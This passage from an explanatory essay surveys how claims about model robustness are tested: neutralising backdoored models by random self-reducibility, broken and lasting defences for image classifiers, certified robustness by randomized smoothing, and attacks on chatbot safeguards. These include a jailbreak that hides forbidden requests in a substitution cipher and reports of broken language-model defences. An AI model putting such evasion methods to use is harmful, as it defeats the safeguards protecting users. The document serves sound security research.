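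Some work on backdoors shows how such an assumption could support a proof. A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) found ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it, if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements in x. The user picks a random input r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first to get f(x). If r varies widely enough, both inputs look random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. A model that is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs then gives a wrong result at most about 2 per cent of the time, whatever x is.

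This is the random self-reducibility that makes every instance of the discrete logarithm problem equally hard. Diagnosis in general lacks the necessary structure, but a particular model may have it. Vaikuntanathan mentions recent evidence of a related pattern in commercial language models. The probabilities a model gives to continuations of one text are close to a weighted combination of the probabilities it gives to continuations of a few unrelated, even nonsensical, texts. Nobody yet knows whether a defence can be built on this pattern, and new models might not share it.

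### Thirteen broken defences

Research on image classifiers has already gone through many rounds of claims and attacks. Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers who propose a defence typically claim that the classifier still labels, say, 60 per cent of a public set of test images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. This claim is a mathematical statement once the classifier and the images are fixed. Anyone with the published model can try to refute it by producing altered images, and anyone else can check those images, so the claim meets the four conditions for informative attack.

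Most such claims have been refuted quickly. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding the information that attackers normally use to choose their changes. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry defeated 13 more defences, whose designers knew about the earlier failures and had tried attacks tailored to their own defences, but not well enough.

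This record is evidence that people can refute claims about trained models. It also shows why trust has been slow to build. Most of the 13 defences came with their own new assumption, close to "this classifier is robust", which puts their designers in Alice's position. Adversarial training, an older method in which the developer trains the classifier on altered images, has lasted much better. Madry and colleagues reported in 2017 that a classifier trained this way got about 47 per cent of attacked images right on a standard set of small pictures, and stronger attacks have since lowered that figure only to about 44 per cent.

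By 2024 the best accuracy on the same test had reached 74 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues, who achieved this result, also fitted a scaling law that predicts accuracy on the test will level off near 90 per cent. People seem to do no better than that, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object.

Other defences come with proofs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter add random noise to many copies of an image and take the most common label. With one setting of the noise, if at least 99 per cent of all possible noisy copies would get the same label, no change smaller than 0.58 can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a large collection of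 photographs, they could guarantee the right label for 49 per cent of the images against changes of up to 0.5. The guarantee doesn't depend on a hardness conjecture, but it does depend on attackers making only small changes, and a sticker on a road sign may be a larger change than it covers.

For chatbots, it is hard even to specify which changes an attacker may make. Vaikuntanathan cites an attack in which researchers wrote forbidden requests in a simple substitution cipher. Commercial models could decode it, but the filters guarding them did not. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 recent defences for language models, most of them in over 90 per cent of attempts, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. In July 2026, testers attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. They broke those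 of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.
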